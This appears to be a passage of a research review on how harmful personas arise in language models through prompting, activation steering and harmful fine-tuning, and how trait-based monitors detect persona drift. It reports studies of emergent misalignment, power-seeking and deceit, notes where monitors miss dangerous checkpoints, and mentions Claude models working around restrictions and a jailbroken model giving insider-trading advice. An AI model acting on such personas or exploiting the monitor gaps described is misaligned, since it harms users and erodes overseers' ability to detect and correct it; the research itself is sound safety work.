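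One possible explanation is that any strong disturbance of the model's activity makes it endorse more harm. Steering with unrelated features at the same strength would test this, but the experiment had no such condition. The reversed result also suggests that developers cannot assume that suppressing a dark feature will make a model less harmful. OpenAI's researchers did improve misaligned models by steering them away from the villain feature, but fine-tuning had made that feature unusually active, whereas the ordinary Llama model had few dark tendencies to suppress.

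Prompting had a far larger effect on the vignettes than steering. Stronger steering could not match the effect of prompting, because with five features instead of three, the model gave usable answers to only 3 of the 12 vignettes.

Each contrast feature also raised the vignette score on its own, by 0.19, 0.34 or 0.32. These effects sum to 0.85, more than the combined effect of 0.77, so the total gives no sign that the features reinforce one another. Berg and Lulla mistakenly report that the combined effect exceeds the sum, and infer reinforcement from this. The features affected different answers. The manipulation feature raised the scores for exploitation without changing those for aggression or callousness, while the "no consequences" feature made the model more willing to ignore bullying.

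### An effect size of 10.62

The headline result in Berg and Lulla is that the contrast features changed behaviour with an effect size of d = 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here M is a group's mean and s is its standard deviation. With the published figures for the vignettes, this is

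d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.09² + 0.05²) / 2) = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong kind of spread for a comparison with people. In this experiment, s measures how much one model's score varies across five runs of the same test, whereas in a human study it measures how much people differ from one another.

The second kind of spread is usually much smaller. Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-5 a Big Five test 20 times and found standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 between people. If people's scores on the vignettes varied as much as their Big Five scores, a shift of 0.77 would give a d of about 0.9 to 1.2, which is still a large effect. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much people differ on these vignettes.

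Dividing by the spread between runs also produces absurd effect sizes, such as the prompted persona's d of about 107 on the vignettes. If a model gave the same answers in every run before steering, and the same answers in every run after it, even the smallest difference between the two sets would have an infinite effect size.

The same formula undermines the paper's claim that steering left the model's cognitive empathy "intact". Psychologists often describe people with dark traits as understanding others' feelings without sharing them, and Berg and Lulla report the same pattern in the steered model. Its callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, but its cognitive empathy also fell, from 3.92 to 3.50. With standard deviations of 0.00 and 0.06, that fall has a d of about 10, nearly as large as the headline effect. A fall of 0.42 can reasonably be called modest, but by the same standard, a rise of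 0.77 on the vignettes is not enormous.

The raw change is more informative. Steering raised the average answer by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, but the model still chose mostly mild answers. Four of the 12 vignettes account for about 75% of the increase. The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it raised scores on these vignettes and the SD3, so the effect would probably be smaller on a new test.

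### The missing lies

The steered model became more likely to exploit people but apparently no more likely to deceive them. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more strongly than other virtues. This would matter for clinical profiles because manipulativeness and deceitfulness are both core facets of antagonism, and a detector for one might miss the other.

In the sender–receiver task, the model can profit by misleading another player. Its answers were the same in every condition, including under the dark prompt that pushed the vignette scores almost to their maximum. The model still sent the same message when the researchers swapped the two options' payoffs. It was apparently recommending one option regardless of who would profit, so its answers are weak evidence about its honesty. In the fine-tuning study, dark training did change the answers on a similar task.

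The two vignettes about deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, are better evidence. Both stayed at the minimum score of 1 under steering. The prompted persona must have scored higher on them, because if both had stayed at 1 and the other ten had reached 5, its average would have been (10 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 4.33, below the actual 4.83. So the model could express deception in these vignettes, but steering did not bring it out.

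Still, two questions are little evidence for separating exploitation from deceit. The four vignettes whose scores rose most all started at 2, where the model was perhaps already less firmly opposed. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. Steering made the model more willing to leave someone's mistaken belief uncorrected for profit, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation. It also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. A clinician could reasonably count both as deceitfulness.

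### Personas that are risky by one method and safe by the other

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compared prompting and steering by the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely, a more practical measure. It tested 24 personas defined by their Big Five traits, plus a neutral one, with about 380 requests on subjects such as fraud, violence and hacking. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. The table shows the rate of unsafe replies for some of the personas on two models.

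| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Gemma-3-27B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3% | Not tested | 10.7% | Not tested |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% | 42.0% | 9.5% |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3% | 45.3% | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| Machiavellianism | 23.5% | 59.8% | 51.3% | 10.8% |
| Narcissism | 35.0% | 59.8% | 39.9% | 10.8% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 10.5% |
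| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 81.8% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

On two of the four models, low conscientiousness was the riskiest single trait to prompt, well ahead of low agreeableness. On the other two, both Qwen models, low agreeableness was slightly riskier. In the experiments of Fitz and colleagues, antagonism affected moral judgement more consistently than disinhibition did, but disinhibition may matter at least as much for whether a model carries out a harmful request. The ranking of prompted personas was similar across all four models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96.

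Steering produced a different risk ranking. The persona that was both conscientious and agreeable was one of the safest on Llama when prompted but the most dangerous when steered. The rates Li and colleagues published for the 24 personas on Llama give a rank correlation of about −0.36 between the two methods. Their description of the ranking as inverted is therefore true of this persona but too strong for the whole set. A persona's risk when prompted is a weak predictor of its risk when steered.

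The explanation that Li and colleagues offer involves refusal, which earlier researchers had linked to a direction in a model's activity. If r is that direction and v is a trait direction, both of length 1, steering changes the projection on r by

change in refusal = α(v · r)

Steering along a trait direction can have side effects that the trait's name doesn't suggest. In Llama, the conscientiousness direction points partly away from the refusal direction, so their dot product, v · r, is negative. If it were −0.2, steering towards high conscientiousness with α = 1 would lower the refusal projection by 0.2, even though a conscientious person would presumably refuse more often.

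By the same formula, steering towards low conscientiousness should raise refusal by 0.2 and make Llama safer. Instead, 29.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt. Steering in either direction raised the rate above 3.3% for all five traits. As with the dilemmas in Berg and Lulla, much of the harm may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. A steered neutral condition or a random direction would help to separate the effect of steering itself from the effect of the trait.

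With stronger steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, gave unsafe replies 28.8% of the time in the neutral condition, 60.0% with the conscientious and agreeable persona, and 25.6% with a persona combining all three dark traits. Only the conscientious and agreeable persona increased unsafe replies beyond the general disturbance from steering, as measured by the neutral condition. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did not show this reversal between the kind and dark personas.

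These "dark" steered personas are also rather indirect. Li and colleagues built them by adding Big Five directions, none of which specifically represented scheming or grandiosity. Machiavellianism and narcissism have identical steered results because both used the same combination of low conscientiousness, low agreeableness, low neuroticism and high extraversion.

Gemma's steered rates were all close to its neutral rate of 10.7%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma resists steering, but the steering may have been too weak. They scaled each trait direction to length 1 and used α = 1 for all four models in the main comparison. A step of that size would cover a fifth of the distance between the activations for high and low conscientiousness if they were 5 units apart in one model, but only a fiftieth if they were 50 units apart in another. The researchers checked that prompting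 and steering expressed personas equally strongly, but only on Llama.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the dose in units of half the distance between the two average activations. They increased the dose until the text stopped being fluent and kept the best setting. In open-ended answers, 11 of 14 models then expressed Big Five traits more strongly when steered than when prompted with a standard method. Prompting's large advantage in Berg and Lulla may therefore reflect their choice of features and dose, or their use of single-digit answers.

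Blas and colleagues found that combining prompting and steering brought out the traits most strongly in 13 of the 14 models. They did not measure how much harm the models did, but their result suggests that safety tests should also try the two methods together.

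## Do harmful personas vary along one dimension or several?

Prompts, fine-tuning and steering have all produced personas that score high on several dark traits at once. If every harmful persona is the same shift from good to bad, the five domain scores all measure that shift, and a single score would detect it equally well. Scoring several traits is useful only if harmful personas have different trait profiles, for example if one is deceitful but careful and another is reckless but honest.

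### The general factor and the dark core

Psychologists face the same question about people. Symptoms of most mental disorders correlate positively, and the general factor at the top of HiTOP represents what they share. Psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a common cause of the symptoms or only a summary of their correlations. Either way, two people with the same level of the general factor can have very different problems, such as depression in one and a record of fraud in the other.

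A simple model splits each trait score x into a general part g and a specific part s:

x = λg + s

If trait scores (x) and the general factor (g) are standardised, two traits that share only the general factor, with the same loading λ, correlate at λ². Clark and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between antagonism and disinhibition, so under these assumptions the general factor would account for 61% of the variance in each, leaving 39% for the specific trait and measurement error. Specific scores can therefore be useful even when the general factor is large.

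The dark core is a narrower idea that covers only what the dark traits share. Lulla and colleagues describe it as a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. Within the Dark Triad, they found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than either was to narcissism in their human sample.

### Evidence for a single direction

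In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions in models' activity for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and behaviours specific to language models, such as sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions stayed highly stable when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. Some directions isolate good or bad social behaviour, including one for an "evil" persona and another called the Semantic Valence Vector. Removing such directions raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, and amplifying them lowered it below 3%. Directions extracted from an ordinary instruction-tuned model also worked on its misaligned versions without adjustment.

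Surprisingly, removing an "evil" direction makes a model worse, possibly because the direction is an axis with a good end as well as a bad one, and a well-behaved model needs it to stay at the good end. That would favour describing harmful personas with a single score. But a misalignment rate is a single number, so a direction that controls it may not show anything about how misaligned models differ from one another.

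Changes in models during training also provide evidence. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured movement along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They ran each combination three times, which gave 48 runs with seven measured changes each.

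The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. This single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Moving along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which could have exaggerated the result, but after a correction for the overlap the axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variation within each model.

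Some of the movement along this axis seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind, so the axis isn't purely a measure of badness. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also supports a common structure. It ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences gave a set of four directions for each of four subject areas. The sets overlapped at 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

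An overlap of about a half is far above chance, but much still differs between subjects. Each set also contains four directions, so the overlap is better evidence for a shared region than for a single dimension. The contrast between reckless and cautious speakers is closer to disinhibition than to antagonism, so a contrast between cruel and kind speakers might have found a different region. Finding the same region would have been stronger evidence for a general factor.

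### One score against seven

Nghiem and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between one score and several. They trained monitors to predict a model's misalignment rate from its internal activity, then tested them on 468 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training) from three new datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this definition.

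| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, allowing for combinations | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, as a weighted sum | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| The dominant axis alone | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| A direction for an evil persona alone | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The dominant axis missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, while the best seven-trait monitor missed four. A weighted sum, which reduces the seven scores to one (second row), was little better than the dominant axis at finding dangerous checkpoints and raised far more false alarms. The best monitor did better because it could respond to particular combinations of traits.

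The seven-trait profile distinguished two Llama models that had moved about the same distance along the dominant axis during training. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time.

The choice of traits also mattered. The same method missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for qualities such as humour, formality and warmth. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions as the full set of seven traits that includes them, so three dimensions may be enough. These three traits come from AI safety research and are not clinical domains, though dishonesty is close to the clinical trait of deceitfulness.

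This is good evidence for measuring more than one trait, but it doesn't show that there are several kinds of harmful persona, because the monitors predicted a single misalignment rate. The extra traits may have helped mainly by distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones, in which case there could still be only one kind of harmful persona.

### Different directions for different training

Several internal features can each produce broad misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas (characters that users invoke to get around safety rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with individual features produced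 misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

The features could reflect several traits, since a clinician would distinguish sarcasm from manipulation, or they could be different routes to the same bad character. Berg and Lulla's steering experiment is more informative because steering different features changed different answers, but it used only 12 vignettes and 20 moral dilemmas.

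Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether different harmful datasets lead to the same persona. They took models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and extracted from each the direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

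The closest pair, code and medicine, had a cosine of 0.27. The other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the training on code with a different random seed gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the low figures.

These results depend on a correction called whitening. A model's activity varies much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated traits look alike. Whitening rescales the directions to remove this effect. The cosine between finance and sports was 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. Such differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement between these results and the finding of large overlap in Qwen2.5-14B.

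Drake and Eberstadt also ran a test that depends less on geometry. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction lowered misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the code-trained model's direction did not lower them. If both models had shifted along the same direction, either removal should have reduced misaligned answers.

The training method affected whether the persona appeared. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to them. A LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions that addition can use. After training on the same insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. A rank-1 LoRA moved the model towards the persona direction (cosine 0.17), while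 full fine-tuning moved it slightly away (−0.10).

Their explanation is that a small addition has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training draws on a bad character that the model can already produce. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the skill without drawing on that character. But full fine-tuning is not safe in general. It produced about 22% misaligned answers in the same model when the training data was bad medical advice, and Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment when they used it to train GPT-4o on insecure code.

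For a clinical scheme, the finding matters mostly for experimental design. If a study induces antagonism with LoRA and disinhibition with full fine-tuning, any difference between the resulting personas could come from the training method. The four datasets in the geometric comparison also differ by subject, not by trait. Training on code and training on sports may produce different internal directions even if a clinician would give both personas the same profile.

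Attempts to push models away from a persona raise another difficulty for the single-line view. Keeping the shared directions out of Qwen2.5-14B during fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt think the training overcompensated for the push. Whatever the cause, developers cannot simply hold a persona at the good end of a single line.

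### Whether deceit is a separate trait

Deceit looks like the best candidate for a separate dimension, because lying increased when Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on dark traits but stayed the same when Berg and Lulla steered a model with dark features. This inference depends heavily on whether the tests could detect a change in lying.

In the fine-tuning study, models trained on all three dark traits told an average of 1.44 profitable lies out of 3, compared with 1.03 for the original models. They seem to have lied more mainly when lying was profitable. In the three trials where the truth helped the other player, they told the truth 2.31 times, hardly less than the original models' 2.41. Training is unlikely to have just made the answers more random, because random answers would have brought both numbers close to 1.5.

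The result for the narcissistic variants is less clear. They lied most often (1.62) but also told the truth least often (1.81). Both scores are fairly close to what guessing would produce, so some of their apparent deceitfulness may be noise.

The lack of change under steering is weaker evidence, because the model's answers didn't depend on the payoffs. When Berg and Lulla let the model explain its choice, its explanations cited a higher payoff for itself on items where both options gave it the same payoff. Results from a task the model misread can't show that steering left its honesty intact. The only remaining evidence on honesty is their two vignettes about deception.

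On balance, these studies do not show that deceit is independent of other dark traits, though it may be harder to change than exploitation. Both teams used Llama-3.3-70B, so a fair test would fine-tune one copy of that model and steer another, then give both a deception task on which the original model's answers change with the payoffs.

### Persona-model collapse

Harmful training might also weaken a model's ability to hold any character consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, comparing each original model with a copy trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each character, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

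They used two metrics. Susceptibility, S, measures how far the characters' answers differ from one another. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the characters' average answers, then averages over the questions. Robustness, R, measures how stable each character's answers are:

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of one character's repeated answers to one question)

If a nurse character averages 4 on a question and a soldier character averages 2, S is 1. If their averages change to 5 and 0 after fine-tuning, S rises to 2.5. If the standard deviation of each character's repeated answers also grows from 0.1 to 0.4, R falls from 10 to 2.5.

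Training on insecure code raised S by 70% on average and lowered R by 75%. S rose mainly because the answers became more extreme, so the larger differences between characters do not show an improvement. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before the training and 73% afterwards. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall, so a broad decline in ability is unlikely to explain these changes.

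Training on secure code also lowered R by 60%, so the fall in R is less specific to harmful training than it looks. However, most of the unstable answers varied by only one point after training on secure code, while 49% to 74% of them varied by two points or more after insecure code. In an earlier abstract, Costa and Vicente reported changes of 55% in S and 65% in R for a slightly different set of models. Other harmful datasets raised S by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, with gentler training settings.

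There is some internal evidence as well. Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with equal variance give a PR of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. In the model's last layer, insecure code lowered PR by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

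Such a small effect fits reasonably well with the stable personality geometry that Aneja and colleagues found. Harmful training may leave the model's representation of traits mostly intact but disturb how the model uses them near the output. Harmful training could also make personas look more one-dimensional than before, because answers at the ends of a scale hide differences of degree.

The misaligned models also differed from models playing villains. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave fairly high ratings to every kind of moral concern when they answered without playing a character. A detector that looked only for an antagonistic self-description would have missed them.

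Costa and Vicente make no clinical comparison, but the closest one is with impairment under Criterion A of the AMPD. Low R resembles an unstable identity, and all-or-nothing answers resemble the black-and-white judgements that clinicians often see in borderline personality disorder. The parallel is loose because Criterion A concerns a person's own identity and relationships, whereas S and R measure how a model plays assigned characters, and a person with a secure identity can still be bad at acting.

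Still, the AMPD's separation of impairment from traits could be useful, because a trait profile describes a persona only if the persona lasts long enough to have one. If R is low, a developer should probably treat that as the main finding and put little weight on whether antagonism scored higher than disinhibition.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have induced each of the five clinical domains separately in a model and then measured all of them. Lulla and colleagues ran a similar but smaller experiment with the Dark Triad. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to each SD3 score, on a five-point scale.

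| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Psychopathic | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| Narcissistic | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |

If there were only one dimension, every change would be the strength of the training, a, multiplied by the sensitivity of the score, b:

change = a × b

If harmful personas varied along one dimension, each row of the table would be a multiple of the others. Psychopathic training fits this almost perfectly, since it had 83% or 84% of the effect of Machiavellian training on all three scores. Narcissistic training had 72% of the effect of Machiavellian training on Machiavellianism and 71% on psychopathy. At that ratio, it would have raised narcissism by about 0.68, but it raised it by 1.04. The extra 0.36 is the only sign of a distinct trait in the table, and with seven original models it could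 be chance. It matches the human pattern, in which narcissism is the most distinct of the three traits. It also resembles the Big Five results of Zierahn and colleagues, where four of the five traits merged.

A clinical version would need five training sets, each with the same questions answered by a character high on one domain, plus a sixth with ordinary answers. The characters should be equally vivid, or the most vividly written one will appear to have the strongest trait. Training on each set five times with LoRA and five times with full fine-tuning would produce 60 models for every original model. Repeating the experiment with prompts and steering would show whether the profiles depend on the method.

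The researchers would then score every model on all five domains and their facets, as well as on S and R. Questionnaires would not be enough, so people and judge models who don't know how a model was trained should also rate its conversations and its work as an agent. Raters who dislike a reply may rate it as worse on every domain, which would create a false general factor. To check for this, the researchers could include human-written replies that clinicians agree are high on only one domain.

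The most informative results would be changes in domains that the training did not target. Some of these changes would be expected even if the scheme worked well, especially between antagonism and disinhibition. The experiment should also test individual facets, for example whether a character trained to be callous but honest starts lying. If callousness training raised deceitfulness as much as deceitfulness training did, separate facet scores would add little. If it left honesty intact, a monitor for callousness alone could miss a character that lies without being callous.

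## Can clinical traits help detect persona drift in use?

A monitor for a chatbot in daily use has to detect harmful characters that nobody planned. Researchers have built several monitors for persona drift, but apparently none that uses a clinical trait model. Some measure how far a model has moved from its default character, in whatever direction. Others track a few traits that matter to AI developers, such as sycophancy.

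### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models can play and located the default assistant among them. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to play each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or demon, while it answers 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
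2. Have another model judge the replies, and discard those in which the role does not come through.
3. Average the activations over the remaining replies, which gives a point for each role.
4. Average the activations for the default assistant on the same questions, and subtract the average of the roles.

The resulting direction points from the average role towards the default assistant. A reply's projection on it is high when the model is in its default character and low when the model has moved away.

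This direction was also close to the main way the roles differ from one another. In all three models, this difference ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was near one end of that range, but somewhere in the middle on every other major difference between roles.

To find out which conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Requests for help with coding or writing kept the three tested models close to their default character. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three well away from it. They moved furthest after messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded an account of its experience or asked for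 writing in a particular voice.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on a slow accumulation over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that has drifted can therefore return to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice until the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Its activity then returned to that range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

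Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the default character correlates with harm. They used system prompts to assign Qwen roles in 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions, including one about ransomware attacks. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Because prompts induced these personas, the correlation could be weaker or stronger for unprompted drift.

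### Limiting movement along the axis

The same direction can hold a model in place. Activation capping sets a minimum projection, τ, and corrects the activation h only when it falls below that minimum:

h becomes h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and a reply projects to 2, the rule adds 3 units along v. If another reply projects to 6, the rule changes nothing. Ordinary steering would push both replies by the same amount.

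Lu and colleagues applied the cap to several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a bad character, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many harmful responses remained, because these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three uncapped models. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the cap would probably do a little worse on new ones.

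They then replayed some conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and talked about leaving the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, but the capped model treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker, but it refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives.

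### The angel and the demon

Two of the 275 roles, angel and demon, are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives harmful answers more often. This is because the fourth step of the method averages all the roles together, which cancels much of what separates good characters from bad ones and leaves mainly their shared difference from the assistant.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with the assistant at (5, 0), the angel at (1, 3) and the demon at (1, −3). The average of the two roles is (1, 0), so the axis is (5, 0) − (1, 0) = (4, 0). The assistant projects to 5 on this axis. The angel and the demon both project to 1, because they differ only in the second entry, which doesn't affect the projection. On a direction from angel to demon, the angel projects to −3, the assistant to 0 and the demon to 3.

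Distance from the default persona therefore shows that a model has changed character, but not what kind of character it has become. A trait score could show this, since a demon persona would presumably score high on antagonism and an angel persona low.

Some evidence suggests that trait directions can help detect persona drift. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted a small Llama model to play eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor and cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as whistleblower and fact checker. The main difference between the roles' activations separated the two groups cleanly, and the default assistant fell near the honest group. Detectors that used only the three main differences transferred better to most new deception datasets than detectors that used the full activations. The sycophancy datasets formed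 two clusters, and a detector trained on one worked poorly on the other, so a single "sycophancy score" may cover two different things.

The Assistant Axis may also fail to detect deceit that is calm and methodical. Lu and colleagues found that the traits most typical of the assistant include being calm, methodical and conscientious, so an agent that falsifies records in that manner might stay close to the default end of the axis. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is another reason to measure deceit separately.

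### Persona vectors as monitors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are trait directions built automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes three ways to use the vectors for monitoring. Projecting a model's activity onto them during a conversation shows whether a trait is rising. Projections can also predict how fine-tuning will shift a trait and identify training data likely to cause an unwanted shift before anyone trains on it.

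A vector for one bad trait can detect most harmful drift, but it also raises many false alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues used an "evil" vector to monitor fine-tuning, it missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a likely reason. Training Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, even though the model's behaviour did not get worse. Training it on harmful advice instead shifted the reading further, but the additional shift was only about half as large. Power-seeking directions apparently respond to other effects of fine-tuning as well, so a reading means little without a comparison with harmless training.

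The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues was much more precise, but its limits matter outside the laboratory. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged the danger before the model's answers crossed the danger threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is therefore more a way to save on repeated behavioural tests than an early warning. When applied to a larger Qwen model, the best version missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration and 16% with it. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

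### An audit of 53 traits

A detector also needs to know which traits a model shows when nothing is wrong. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each of 53 traits, they computed a persona vector, steered the model with increasing strength and had a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

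- Natural: the trait scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- Steerable: the trait scores below 70 without steering, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- Intractable: the trait scores below 70 and steering hardly raises it, or the model refuses to produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| 17 traits of a therapist, such as empathy and excessive validation | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
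| 19 general traits, such as evil, anger and the Big Five | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 5 intractable |
| 8 traits of a primary school teacher, such as patience | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
| 9 traits of a working agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 natural | 9 natural |

The therapist traits describe how a clinician should or should not treat a patient. They are not symptoms of personality pathology, but some describe ways a chatbot could harm a vulnerable user. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated ten of the 17 as undesirable, and neither model expressed any of those ten by default. Steering could easily induce many of them, including premature reassurance and over-intimate behaviour. Of all 53 traits, hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy were among those that increased most under steering.

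The natural traits pose a problem for drift detection. Both models were autonomous, goal-oriented and opportunistic by default. When Claude models worked around restrictions or attacked real systems, they may have been showing an exaggerated form of their normal character as agents. A monitor that looks for departures from the default could easily miss such behavior.

The intractable traits pose a different problem. Zeng and colleagues could not compute an "evil" vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil replies. They took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model, whose evil score then reached about 62. A developer could borrow a vector for antagonism in the same way. But the audit did not include a comparison with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies, so the labels are only approximate.

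### Monitoring without access to the model's internals

Most people who use a commercial model cannot read its activations. They can only ask it questions and look at the answers, and Kaplan's instrument shows how to do that with known precision. It puts the same set of questions to a model before and after a change, has another model label each answer as aligned or not, and subtracts one rate from the other. It also tests the unchanged model against itself, which shows how large a difference chance alone produces. The smallest drift it can reliably detect is

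minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. In one comparison, 30 questions, each in six wordings, could detect a drift of 8 percentage points. Detecting a drift of 4 points would take about 120 questions.

In Kaplan's preliminary run with seven kinds of question, training a model on harmful advice did not change its overall score, but it did make the model more inclined to seek resources and influence for itself. New questions confirmed the change, with the self-interest score falling by 12 points. Averaging can therefore hide drift in one trait, which is a reason to score clinical traits separately rather than as a total.

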